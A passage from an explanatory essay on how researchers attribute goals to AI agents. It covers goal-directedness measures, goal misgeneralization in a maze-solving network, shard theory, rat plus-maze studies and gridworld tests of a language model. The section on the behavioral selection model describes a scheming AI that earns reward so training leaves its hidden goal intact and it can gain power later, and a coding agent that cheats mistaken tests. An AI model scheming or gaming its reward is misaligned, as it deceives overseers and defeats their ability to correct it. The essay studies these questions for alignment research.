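The verdict on the wall-follower is less well supported. Orseau and colleagues say that a simple rule about turning accounts for its behaviour, though it is tempting to say that "it wants to avoid walls". They may be right, but their calculation didn't compare these two descriptions, since the only goals in the agent mixture were balloons.

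Another path shows that the result depends on which hypotheses the mixtures contain. The system headed for one balloon, then turned towards the green one before reaching the first. When the agent could have only one goal throughout, it scored 92.14 against the device's 64.49. Lower scores are better, so the system looked like a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change along the way, with a probability of switching that shrank as the path grew longer. The agent's score fell to 30.30, and the system looked like an agent. The method therefore treats a constant goal as one hypothesis among others, not as a requirement for being an agent.

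In the definition of goal misgeneralization that Langosco and colleagues give, this comparison settles only whether the agent is pursuing some goal. Which goal it has is a separate calculation, in which each candidate's probability is proportional to

(probability of the path given the goal) × (prior probability of the goal).

The first calculation can therefore strongly favour "agent" while the second leaves several goals plausible. In their video games, Langosco and colleagues showed only that one plausible unintended goal fitted the behaviour, and they acknowledged that others might fit too. They also acknowledge that a useful prior over goals, which both calculations need, is generally hard to define. Shah and colleagues' looser definition avoids this difficulty but doesn't provide a number.

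### How much a goal predicts

Classifying a system as either an "agent" or a "device" ignores degrees of goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how much better an observer can predict an agent's decisions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which scores outcomes. A policy can serve U well or badly, so the observer needs a prediction for each level of success. For every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it. This keeps the prediction from assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and how well it does. The observer then picks whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's actual behaviour,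 and subtracts the score for guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over q of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln q(D | what the agent observes) − ln(1/n_D) ) ].

Here π is the agent's policy, q ranges over the most-random policies for U, D over the agent's decisions, and n_D is the number of options at decision D. E_π is the average over what happens when the agent follows π. For a single decision, q gives each option d a probability proportional to e^(β·E[U | d]), where E[U | d] is the expected utility of d. β measures how reliably the agent serves the goal. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach the best available.

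MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mouse that can go left or right and goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. Suppose that the mazes also have a corner that the mouse might be heading for, and that cheese and corner both lie to the right. Reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best prediction sets β to ln 2, which gives "right" a probability of 0.8. The score is

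0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.500 + 0.693 ≈ 0.19.

A perfectly reliable mouse would score ln 2, or about 0.69. The goal of reaching the corner also scores 0.19, because in these mazes it leads to the same predictions as the goal of reaching the cheese.

Now put the cheese on the left and leave the corner on the right, and suppose that the mouse goes each way half the time. The best that either goal can do is to predict an even split:

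0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0.

An observer who had thought only of cheese and corner might decide that the mouse has no goal. But suppose that the cheese was close by in half of these mazes. The mouse went to the cheese in 90% of those, and to the corner in 90% of the rest. It still went each way half the time overall. The goal "the cheese if it is near, otherwise the corner" now scores

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37.

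Over 20 such choices, this goal would make the mouse's behaviour nearly 1,600 times as probable as coin-tossing would. Neither simple description is any use in these mazes, but there is a pattern in when each one succeeds, as there would be for Ella if Brown did better on weekdays. In the formula, the conditional goal is a single utility function that takes the distance to the cheese into account, but this doesn't settle whether it is really one goal or two.

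Multiplying U by any nonzero number, including −1, leaves the MEG score unchanged, so a mouse that reliably avoids cheese gets the same score for cheese as one that reliably finds it. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for policies that do worse than chance would fix this.

The choice of outcomes has a larger effect. If the outcomes include the agent's own actions, every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score because, as with the lectern, some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would reveal little. If the outcomes leave out the one the agent cares about, the score is too low.

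### Why a known goal may not be enough

Dennett's four steps require beliefs as well as desires. Doctors who want a patient to recover will choose the treatment they think will work, so we can't predict their choice from that desire alone. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much an agent's behaviour in one environment reveals about what it would do in another.

Their main results rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the agent behaves as if it had a model of causes and effects, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the model is right about the effects of every option in the training environment, a condition they call grounding. Finally, they assume that the observer knows the utility the agent pursues and has data on what happens under every option.

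In the running example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. A good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. In training, 40% of patients have a particular blood pressure. All of these patients would do well on B, and half would do well on A. The question is which treatment the AI will prefer when it treats people who also take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

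Nothing changes for the 40% who had that level anyway, and they contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B's advantage. The other 60% had a different blood pressure in training, so the training data contain nothing about how they would respond at the new level. The AI might believe that B would help all of them and A none, or the reverse. Its estimate of B's advantage could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. This range includes both positive and negative values, so an observer who knows exactly what the AI wants still can't predict which treatment it will choose.

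The general rule has the same form. Suppose that an intervention sets some variable to the value z, that outcomes are either good or bad, and that the agent has no other information about the case. The observer can rule out an option d* if and only if some other option d satisfies

P_d(good outcome and z) − P_d*(good outcome and z) > 1 − P_d*(z).

The left side is d's advantage among cases that training showed at z, and the right side is the share of cases that training never showed at z. For the two treatments, the condition for ruling out A is 0.2 > 0.6, which is false.

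Observing an agent that has good models of several environments narrows the range. If the observer and the agent know only that the environment will change, not how, past behaviour can't rule out any option.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions one at a time. The most relevant case here is an agent that has learned to pursue a stand-in for the utility the observer sees. Suppose that whenever the observed outcome is good, there is at least a 90% chance that it is also good by the agent's standard. The lower limit on B's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two standards are related, the limits become completely uninformative. Researchers trying to find out an agent's goal may be close to that situation.

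It also follows that a surprising choice in a new environment doesn't by itself refute the attributed goal, because the agent may have that goal and a belief the observer didn't expect.

### How finely to specify a goal

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In some of their examples, the agent's actions make no difference to whether it reaches the goal. In a grid without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than wander at random, so it looks the same as a mouse that doesn't care about cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns, random movement is a perfect strategy for reaching the black hole.

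If all of the mouse's options are equally good for a goal, the goal predicts only an even spread of choices, so MEG is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that a score of 0 can't show that the mouse lacks the goal when no behaviour could have scored higher. That is true, and MacDermott and colleagues agree. They treat the score as evidence and warn that a lack of evidence is not a lack of goal-directedness. The obvious next step is to test the mouse in a grid that contains cheese, where its choices could score above 0.

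The black hole is a more awkward case because the score depends on how the observer sets up the problem, for instance on whether getting there sooner counts as better. If a goal made no difference to what the mouse would do in *any* environment, the claim that the mouse has it would be meaningless on this view. Someone who thinks that goals are inner states will find that unacceptable. A defender of the predictive view will say that such a goal, like the lectern's desire to stay put, adds nothing to our predictions.

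Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is harder to answer. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal could be to eat cheese, or to eat this cheese now. In a grid with one piece that the mouse can eat on arrival, the two goals predict the same moves and get the same score. An experimenter can separate them by swapping the piece for another or by delaying the meal. But that leaves open whether the goal includes cream cheese, or cheese in a different grid. Someone can always add another condition to the description of the goal, and finding out whether it belongs may take another experiment.

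MEG tends to favour the narrower description of a goal. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues scored agents that moved optimally through a small grid towards a rewarded region, which they made larger from one agent to the next. The score for the true goal fell as the region grew, because more policies would have done well by chance. But when they searched for the best-scoring goal, the score stayed high, because each agent went to the nearest rewarded squares and so behaved like an agent whose goal included only those squares.

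MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. A high score for an outcome therefore doesn't show that the agent wants that outcome for its own sake.

Dennett's discussion of thermostats suggests an answer to the problem of detail. Very little about a simple thermostat makes warming the room its goal, because the same mechanism, connected to different equipment, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. A more complex thermostat might also use a camera to spot shivering people, choose its fuel and check the weather stripping. The more its behaviour depends on such things, the fewer other jobs it could do, and the more specific a goal an observer can justifiably attribute to it. In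 practice there may eventually be only one goal that the observer can attribute, though Dennett says that this never happens in principle.

By this standard, "eat cheese" and "eat this cheese now" are different goals for a mouse only if they predict different reactions when the cheese is swapped for another piece or delayed. Otherwise, the more detailed wording doesn't improve the prediction. People's own desires can also be less definite than the words for them. For example, someone who orders baked beans usually has no particular number of beans in mind.

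### Testing a relative claim

A score that depends on the observer's list of goals can still be wrong about the world. Researchers can write down the candidate goals, the range of situations and the allowed kinds of error, fit the description to some of the agent's choices, and see how well it predicts the others. Brown and Young tested their maze agents this way, and the predictions could have failed. Anyone who thinks the list left out the right goal can add it and run the comparison again, as with the mouse and the nearby cheese.

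Rajcic and Søgaard accept much of this. They are open to treating such measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings. They consider the measures unsuitable, for example, when several agents react to one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to predict what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. They also insist that a score describes how well a model fits an agent, not a property of the agent itself. Dennett's defenders can grant that the score depends on the model, since how well a given model fits is still a matter of fact.

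A good fit in familiar situations isn't enough, though. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment. They suggest that studying how behaviour changes under interventions might separate true goals, which keep predicting well when circumstances change, from spurious ones that were only correlated with them.

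On this view, it is therefore well posed to ask which of several goals best predicts what the agent does in given situations, and by how much. The answer may be that two goals tie, or that a fixed rule predicts better than any of them. The question is not well posed if it asks for one true goal beyond everything the agent does and would do. If "cheese" and "corner" have predicted the mouse's behaviour equally well in every maze so far, a new maze may still separate them, because what the mouse would do there is also part of the pattern. If no possible maze could separate them, there would be no further fact about which goal the mouse has.

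## The view that an agent has several motivations, activated by context

One of the maze-solving networks that Langosco and colleagues trained is a real counterpart to the mouse that goes for the cheese if it is near and otherwise for the corner. Researchers who later studied the network concluded that it had several goals, and that features of the maze determined which one guided its behaviour. If they are right, nobody can say which goal such an agent pursues without specifying its situation.

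The main source of this view is shard theory, a research programme that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started. (Turner is the TurnTrout who questioned the case for wrapper-minds.)

### How rewards could build several motivations

A shard is a set of computations that influences an agent's decisions in particular contexts, and that training strengthened because it led to reward in similar contexts. In the usual example, the taste of sugar triggers a reward signal in a baby's brain, which strengthens whatever thoughts and movements came just before the baby drank some juice. When a similar bottle appears, the same computations become active again and the baby reaches for it. Other rewards build other shards, such as one for playing with toys and one for getting the attention of adults. A baby may waver between the juice and an interesting adult.

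Something similar happens in policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes the one behind the maze networks. After an agent takes action a in state s, the algorithm changes the network's weights θ in proportion to

A(s, a) × ∇θ ln π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives action a in state s, and ∇θ ln π(a | s) is the direction of change in the parameters θ that raises this probability fastest. The advantage, A(s, a), is how much better the outcome was than expected. If a mouse at a junction could expect 4 points but turns right and gets 10, the advantage is 6, and the update makes a right turn more likely at that junction.

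The update applies to the state in which the agent acted. The tendency to turn right spreads to other junctions only as far as the network treats them as similar. Reward enters the formula only as part of a multiplier, so the update doesn't require the network to represent reward or aim at it.

The essay *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* compares the result of training with reward to a forest. Actions that lead directly to reward are the trunks, and actions that bring the agent to a trunk grow as branches. An agent on a branch does what has worked in similar situations and needn't think about where the branch leads. A shard consists of all the computations that led to one kind of reward in the past. If the developers set the reward to zero everywhere, some training algorithms would stop updating the network, and the agent would behave exactly as before.

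A shard can represent an outcome and plan for it, or it can be little more than a reflex, so an agent with several shards doesn't necessarily have several goals.

### What the view does not need

Shard theorists also make much bolder claims. They hold that people acquire most of their values in this way during their lives. They expect researchers to learn which sequence of rewards produces which values, and to use that knowledge to give AI systems good values. They think it is a mistake to split the alignment problem into choosing the right objective and getting the agent to adopt it.

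Someone can reject all of this and still think that a maze agent has several motivations. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* recommends judging shard theory's claims one at a time. It fully accepts that the whole course of training, not just the reward function, shapes an agent. It accepts the account of shards only tentatively, and it is undecided about whether the usual division of the alignment problem makes sense.

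The view is less opposed to the single-goal view than it looks, because shard theorists expect that shards that can plan will gain power over those that can't. For example, a person's "be healthy" shard can lead them to choose a route that avoids the sweet shop. The "sweets" shard then never becomes active, so nothing strengthens it. Over time, an agent could end up with fewer motivations than it started with. Ruthenis also expects general goals to replace local ones, so the disagreement is partly about how far this process goes.

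### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of the maze network, each with 3.5 million parameters. The mouse started at the bottom left. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode. The cheese was always in the top-right square for the first network, somewhere in the top-right 2 × 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 × 15.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, mainly studied the 5 × 5 version. When they allowed the cheese to be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes passed it by on the way to the top-right corner. They wanted to know whether this was random or depended on the maze.

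They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept those with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They also dropped mazes with the cheese in the training region. In the 5,239 runs that remained, the mouse got the cheese 71.4% of the time, so anyone who always guessed "cheese" would have been right that often. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, to 80% of the mazes and tested it on the rest. It was right 82.4% of the time using only three features:

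- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of the three distances was large, so its choice was not purely random. But using these distances to predict the choice reduced wrong guesses only from 28.6% to 17.6%, a 38% reduction.

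The features are also hard to separate. The two distances from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886. Leaving out the cheese's distance from the corner cut the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, says the procedure is not fully rigorous and is confident only about the first two features on the list. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the third feature made no difference.

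The other networks gave similar results. The first two features had the expected effect in all 13 networks trained with regions of 3 × 3 or larger, though with only about 550 mazes for each network. The weight on the third feature was at or near zero in five of these networks and had the wrong sign in a sixth. This matters because the third feature is important in the argument about whether the mouse has one goal.

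### Inside the network

The network has 128 channels about halfway through. Each is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that works as a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 in which high values marked the position of the cheese.

To check this, they ran the network on 200 mazes, each time replacing the activity in those 11 channels with activity from a different maze. The replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the second figure should have been about zero, so they must carry other information too.

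The effect looks much smaller when averaged over every square in 30 mazes. Swapping in activity from a random maze changed action probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The average effect is probably small because most squares are in corridors, where the mouse has little to decide.

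The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting a single number in one channel to a high value. The mouse then often went to the matching place and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

In another experiment, they recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference from the activity made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to go there. In one maze they showed, making both changes at once produced both effects.

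The experiments show how the cheese comes to influence the mouse's choices, but they don't establish that the mouse has two separate desires that can each be turned up or down. Subtracting the cheese difference usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A mouse with a single goal that involved both the cheese and the corner would also need to register where the cheese was, and would also ignore cheese it couldn't see.

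### Did training ever reward the corner?

The usual account of goal misgeneralization fits the network trained with the cheese always in the top-right square, because going to that square earned the same full reward as going to the cheese.

Turner points out that the 5 × 5 network doesn't fit the idea that training simply picks out a goal that earns the most reward. A mouse that went to the corner and stopped would often have missed the cheese, and a mouse that went to the top-right region would still have had to find the cheese there. On that idea, the mouse should have learned to go to the cheese wherever it was. Instead it learned an attraction to the corner that would not have earned full reward on its own.

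Shard theory offers a natural explanation. Moving up and to the right nearly always helped early in a training episode, and going to nearby cheese helped near the end. Training strengthened each tendency in the context where it was useful. Turner reports predicting, before seeing any tests, that the mouse would tend to go to the top-right region and look for cheese more strongly once there. Someone who assumed that the network would learn a random reward function consistent with its training could not have predicted this, because such a function can reward anything outside the training mazes, including a visit to the bottom-left square.

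The argument also exposes a gap in how researchers choose conflict tests. They usually start from candidate goals, which are goals that would explain the agent's behavior in training. "Go to the corner" doesn't strictly qualify, because it doesn't explain how the 5 × 5 mouse kept finding the cheese in training. A test that compared only candidate goals could therefore have missed the mouse's tendency to go to the corner.

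Turner has shown that the corner wasn't the mouse's only goal, but not that the mouse had more than one, because the combined goal "go to the cheese if it is near, otherwise towards the corner" fit the training. His argument does count against the idea that reward decides which goal an agent learns and everything else only breaks ties, though one of his readers doubted that anyone believes that.

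### Rats in a plus-maze

Psychologists argued about a very similar question in the 1940s and 1950s. A rat that always starts in the south arm of a plus-shaped maze and finds food in the west arm may have learned where the food is, or it may have learned to turn left. Starting the rat in the north arm distinguishes the two, because a rat that learned the location will turn right, into the west arm, while a rat that learned the turn will go left, into the east arm.

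Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, recounts the dispute over whether rats more naturally learn places or turns. Edward Tolman thought that rats form expectations about their surroundings, and his supporters predicted that places would come more naturally. Followers of Clark Hull, who explained behaviour by habits linking stimuli to responses, predicted the opposite. Experiments supported both sides. Rats tended to learn places in rooms with plenty to see and turns in plain surroundings, and researchers later found that stress favours learning turns. Reviewing the evidence in 1957, Frank Restle concluded that rats are not by nature either kind of learner and that further experiments to settle the matter would be fruitless. To be well posed, the question had to specify conditions such as the room and the amount of training.

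Packard and McGaugh later used the maze to show that one rat can have both kinds of learning at once. In *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place* (1996), they trained rats with four trials a day for 14 days, and tested them once from the opposite arm on Day 8 and again on Day 16. Three minutes before each test, they injected either salt water or lidocaine, which temporarily silences brain tissue. The lidocaine went into the hippocampus or part of the caudate nucleus.

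| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Went to the place | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the place | Went to the place |

With longer training, ordinary rats switched from going to the place to repeating the turn. The rats in the bottom row had the same training and received the drug only just before the tests, so they had presumably also learned the turn. But when the drug inactivated the caudate nucleus, they went to the place instead. Packard and McGaugh conclude that the memory of the place stays intact after it stops guiding behaviour. Testing an untreated rat only on Day 16 would not have revealed that memory.

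Rats don't always switch from going to the same place to repeating the same turn. Goodman notes that rats in water mazes often begin with no preference, or begin by repeating the turn and learn the place later. Some studies have found the switch only in males, and that females' behaviour depends on their oestrogen levels.

It is less clear that the rats had more than one *goal*. Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020), in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, reproduced the results with a computer model that has two learning systems. One learns how places are connected and where the reward is, and the other learns which movements pay off in response to nearby landmarks. The model combines them by a weighted average:

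value of an action = P × (place system's estimate) + (1 − P) × (response system's estimate).

Suppose the place system gives 1 to a right turn and 0 to a left turn, and the response system does the reverse. If P, the weight on the place system, is 0.7, the right turn has the higher combined value, 0.7 to 0.3. If P falls to 0.4, the left turn has the higher value, 0.6 to 0.4. P depends on how reliable each system's recent predictions have been. It falls during training as the response system gets better at predicting reward, and the model also has a bias towards that system because it needs less computation.

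Both systems estimate how much food reward an action will bring, so a model with one goal and two ways of pursuing it is enough to explain the switch. There is also evidence that only one of the strategies aims at the food. Geerts and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers let rats eat their fill before the test. Rats that would otherwise have gone to the place tended to repeat the turn instead. Repeating the turn didn't depend on how much the food was worth to them, so it looks more like a heuristic, a learned rule that doesn't represent an outcome.

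Plus-maze experiments are good evidence that different systems can control an animal's behaviour at different times, and that a single test reveals only the system in control at the time. They are weaker evidence that an animal has several goals.

### Why training may not favour a single goal

For AI systems, the most detailed argument that several motivations could survive training comes from the behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025. The model treats an AI's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions in some contexts. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes earns reward. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. To judge how strongly training would favour a motivation, Mallen and Shlegeris use a causal diagram to assess how much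 pursuing that result would help the motivation keep its influence until the AI is in use.

Take a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that rates the agent's work. Some of the test cases contain mistakes. Very different agents could all earn the highest possible reward:

- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as a world full of paperclips. It earns reward so that training will leave its motives alone and it can gain power later.
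- A kludge has several narrower motivations, such as passing correct tests, passing mistaken tests and pleasing the reward model, in just the right proportions.

None of the motivations in the kludge would earn the highest reward alone. For example, an agent that cared only about correct tests would lose points on the mistaken ones. But the motivations together produce the same code as the reward-seeker. Training that responds only to behaviour can't favour one agent over another that behaves the same way, so even perfect training performance doesn't imply a single goal. The mouse attracted to both the cheese and the corner is a small example of a kludge.

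Other pressures could still favour one broad motivation over many narrow ones. Suppose the AI meets a new type of task, for which it has no existing motivation, but can work out what would score well. Training will then strengthen a reward-seeking motivation, because it uses that knowledge and a narrow one doesn't. Ruthenis makes a similar argument. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this effect to the way language models learn general patterns of language instead of memorising texts, because a general pattern is useful more often. One broad motivation might also use fewer of the network's parameters than many narrow ones.

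Narrow motivations, however, are quick to act on, because an agent that simply likes passing tests doesn't have to work out why passing them would be useful. More importantly, training may not be varied enough to make a kludge of narrow motivations fail. Developers might use only a handful of types of reward function, and one motivation for each type would then be enough. Ruthenis assumed much more varied training. How closely real training matches that assumption is an empirical question, and the answer could vary between developers.

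Motivations also don't need to be the best possible ones to survive. If an AI never tries some form of cheating that would earn high reward, training can't reinforce that cheating. An early penalty for one kind of cheating might also put the agent off a subtler kind that would have been rewarded. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that if such accidents have large effects, their model won't predict motivations well. The model also leaves out most of what might happen when an AI reflects on its own motives, which Ruthenis expects to merge many goals into one.

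### What kind of thing is a shard?

One of Turner's critics asked whether a shard is a policy, a utility function that applies only in some contexts, or something else. The critic added that the published accounts did not seem to rule out treating shards as small agents that each have their own utility function and become active in particular contexts. If shards could be treated that way, it would be unclear what shard theorists were denying when they rejected talk of utility functions.

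Without a definition of a shard, nobody has a procedure for finding shards in a network or counting them. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* defines them in terms of computations that previously led to reward. But according to the essay, this definition is so broad that, for agents trained by policy gradients alone, it is hard to draw predictions from it that are both surprising and falsifiable.

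Turner replied that the predictions are what matter, and that people can check whether a mouse goes to the top-right region and then looks for cheese even if the reasoning behind the prediction was informal. Turner prefers informal reasoning that gets the answer right to formal reasoning that doesn't. Turner also agreed that shard theory needs more precision, and said this was the reason for starting the maze project.

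The reply works for predicting where the mouse will go, but it doesn't help count the mouse's motivations. Although eleven channels track the cheese, nobody thinks the mouse has eleven desires for it. Shard theorists also have no agreed way to decide whether "move up and to the right" and "go to the corner" are one motivation or two. For now, saying that the mouse has "several" motivations means that its behaviour depends on context in ways that no simple goal seems to capture.

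### One goal that trades distance against location?

A fairly simple, unchanging goal may explain why the mouse's behaviour changes with distance. Suppose the mouse values the cheese and the corner at 10 each, and every step of delay reduces the value by a tenth. A corner 10 steps away is then worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5. Cheese 5 steps away is worth about 5.9, so the mouse goes for the cheese. Cheese 15 steps away is worth only about 2.1, so it goes to the corner.

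Grietzer answers that such a mouse would care only about the number of steps, since an equally long walk means the same delay whether the cheese is just behind a wall or far across the maze. Yet straight-line distances helped to predict what the real mouse did, and the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner helped most.

A more elaborate goal avoids this problem, as Grietzer acknowledges. Suppose the mouse receives value on every turn, and more the closer it is to the corner. It also gets a fixed bonus for touching the cheese, prefers value sooner rather than later, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the game. Going to cheese that is many steps away would keep the mouse from the high-value squares for longer, and going to cheese far from the corner would mean spending that time on low-value squares. This single, unchanging goal would produce both of the effects that Grietzer is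 confident about. It would not explain why the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese should matter, but the evidence for that feature is the weakest. Grietzer doubts that a goal of this kind would fit the detailed data but thinks it should be tested fairly.

We can test whether the mouse has a fixed goal without guessing what the goal is. The mouse sees the whole maze from the start, so if it has one fixed goal, it has no reason to change course on the way. If its motivations instead become active near their objects, it might set out for the corner and then turn back when its path takes it close to the cheese. Grietzer tentatively suspects that the network's priorities do change with the mouse's position in this way. The statistics can't settle this because they record only one choice per maze. A test would need the network's preferences at many squares of the same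 maze, and enough runs to rule out chance reversals, since its moves are partly random.

Grietzer thinks that shards might describe the mouse more briefly than a single utility function would, even if the mouse turns out to be consistent. The utility function might need an odd mixture of distances, which the history of training explains. In training, the mouse went to cheese that was close both to itself and to the corner, and in the tests it was more likely to go for cheese when the situation was more like training. By Dennett's standard, the shorter description would have captured a real pattern, but nobody can apply that standard until both descriptions are detailed enough to compare. Turner thinks the useful question is which account would have predicted the behaviour in advance, since some reward function nearly always fits afterwards.

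A reader of Grietzer's analysis objected that the network was too weak to be much evidence about smarter agents. A larger network with more training might learn an explicit pathfinding method and get the cheese far more reliably, and "it seeks cheese" would then be both simpler and more accurate than an explanation in terms of shards. That could well happen, but greater ability wouldn't be enough by itself. In the 5 × 5 training mazes, heading for the corner and then looking for the cheese already worked, so more training on the same mazes would do little to weaken the mouse's attraction to the corner. Varying the cheese's position should do more, but the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 × 15 squares was still less likely to go for the cheese the further it lay from the corner.

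## The view that the model has no goal of its own

The rats that repeated a turn after eating their fill were probably following a rule that used to lead to food, rather than trying to get food. Much of what AI agents do may be like this, or may just be noise, and if so it is a mistake to ask which goal lies behind it. A language model's behaviour may instead serve a goal that belongs to a character the model is playing. Even if that goal were stable and a test could reveal it, it would be wrong to call it the model's.

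### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as an agent in a grid world. The model received a text map of the whole grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. Some grids included a key (K) and a door (D), and the prompt explained both.

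When a locked door blocked its way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. With the door removed but the key left in place, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In other grids, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, which the agent picked up in 67.3% of runs.

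The 75% figure describes only a small share of moves. In the grids without a door, 97.2% of moves were still optimal, so only about one in fifty strayed towards the key, and some of those would have done so by chance. The grids with two routes give clearer evidence, because an agent that didn't care about the key or about which side it walked on would pick up the key about half the time. The key may not have done any harm there, since the agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a gap that chance could easily produce in about 100 runs of each.

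Simple heuristics don't explain the rest of the agent's behaviour well. The researchers rotated grids, reflected them, and swapped the start and the goal, and found no significant difference in performance. A rule like "move up and to the right", which worked for the mouse in its training mazes, would have failed in a rotated grid.

The share of the agent's moves that were optimal fell from 100% in grids without walls to 66.6% in the most maze-like grids. Its mistakes don't show that it lacked a goal, since it may have misread the map. To check, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the agent's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map.

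This suggests that the agent was often confused about where things were, though the evidence is limited. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real map slightly better than the reconstructed one, and some wrong moves would fit a blurry map by chance. In preliminary experiments, the researchers altered the model's moves only when they changed its activity in every layer at once.

### A habit or a minor goal?

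Arghal and colleagues suspect that the task in the prompt conflicted with something the model had learned earlier, such as the link between keys and progress in games. Their guess fits two explanations. The key might trigger a heuristic that makes moves towards it more likely, whatever the key is for. Or having the key might be a minor goal, nearly always outweighed by the goal of reaching the target square.

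The agent often took the key when doing so had no downside and usually ignored it otherwise. A minor goal would explain this, but so would a weak heuristic, because a slight influence matters most when two moves are otherwise equally good.

The experiment with the well-fed rats used outcome devaluation, a test that *Predictive representations* (2024) traces to work by Adams and Dickinson in the early 1980s. An action aimed at a reward should stop when the reward loses its value, whereas a habit should continue. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to run this test on a language-model agent. Researchers can set the reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless.

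Removing the door was already a kind of devaluation, because it made the key useless. The agent went from always picking up the key to doing so in 17% of runs. So most of the key's attraction came from its usefulness, and only the remainder needs another explanation.

Telling the agent again that the key is useless might not show whether its remaining pursuit of the key is a goal or a habit, because neither an agent that likes having keys for their own sake nor one acting from habit would have a reason to stop. Putting a wall between the agent and the key would be more informative. An agent following a rule of stepping towards the key would get stuck against the wall, whereas one that wanted the key would first move away from it to get around. Researchers could also change how the agent obtains the key, say by making it stand on a different square. A goal, unlike a habit, should carry over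 to the new method. Even these tests would need supporting evidence from the model's internals, because, as *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* points out, an agent can solve a simple task in many ways.

Heuristics may explain a few of this agent's odd moves, but a "device" explanation of everything it did would need a fixed rule that works for doors, useful keys and rotated grids. It's much simpler to say that the agent was trying to reach the goal square.

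### When the errors are noise

An agent might also lack a goal because its behaviour is erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study whether models that fail do so in a consistent direction or differently each time. They give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and 1 if all its error comes from scatter.

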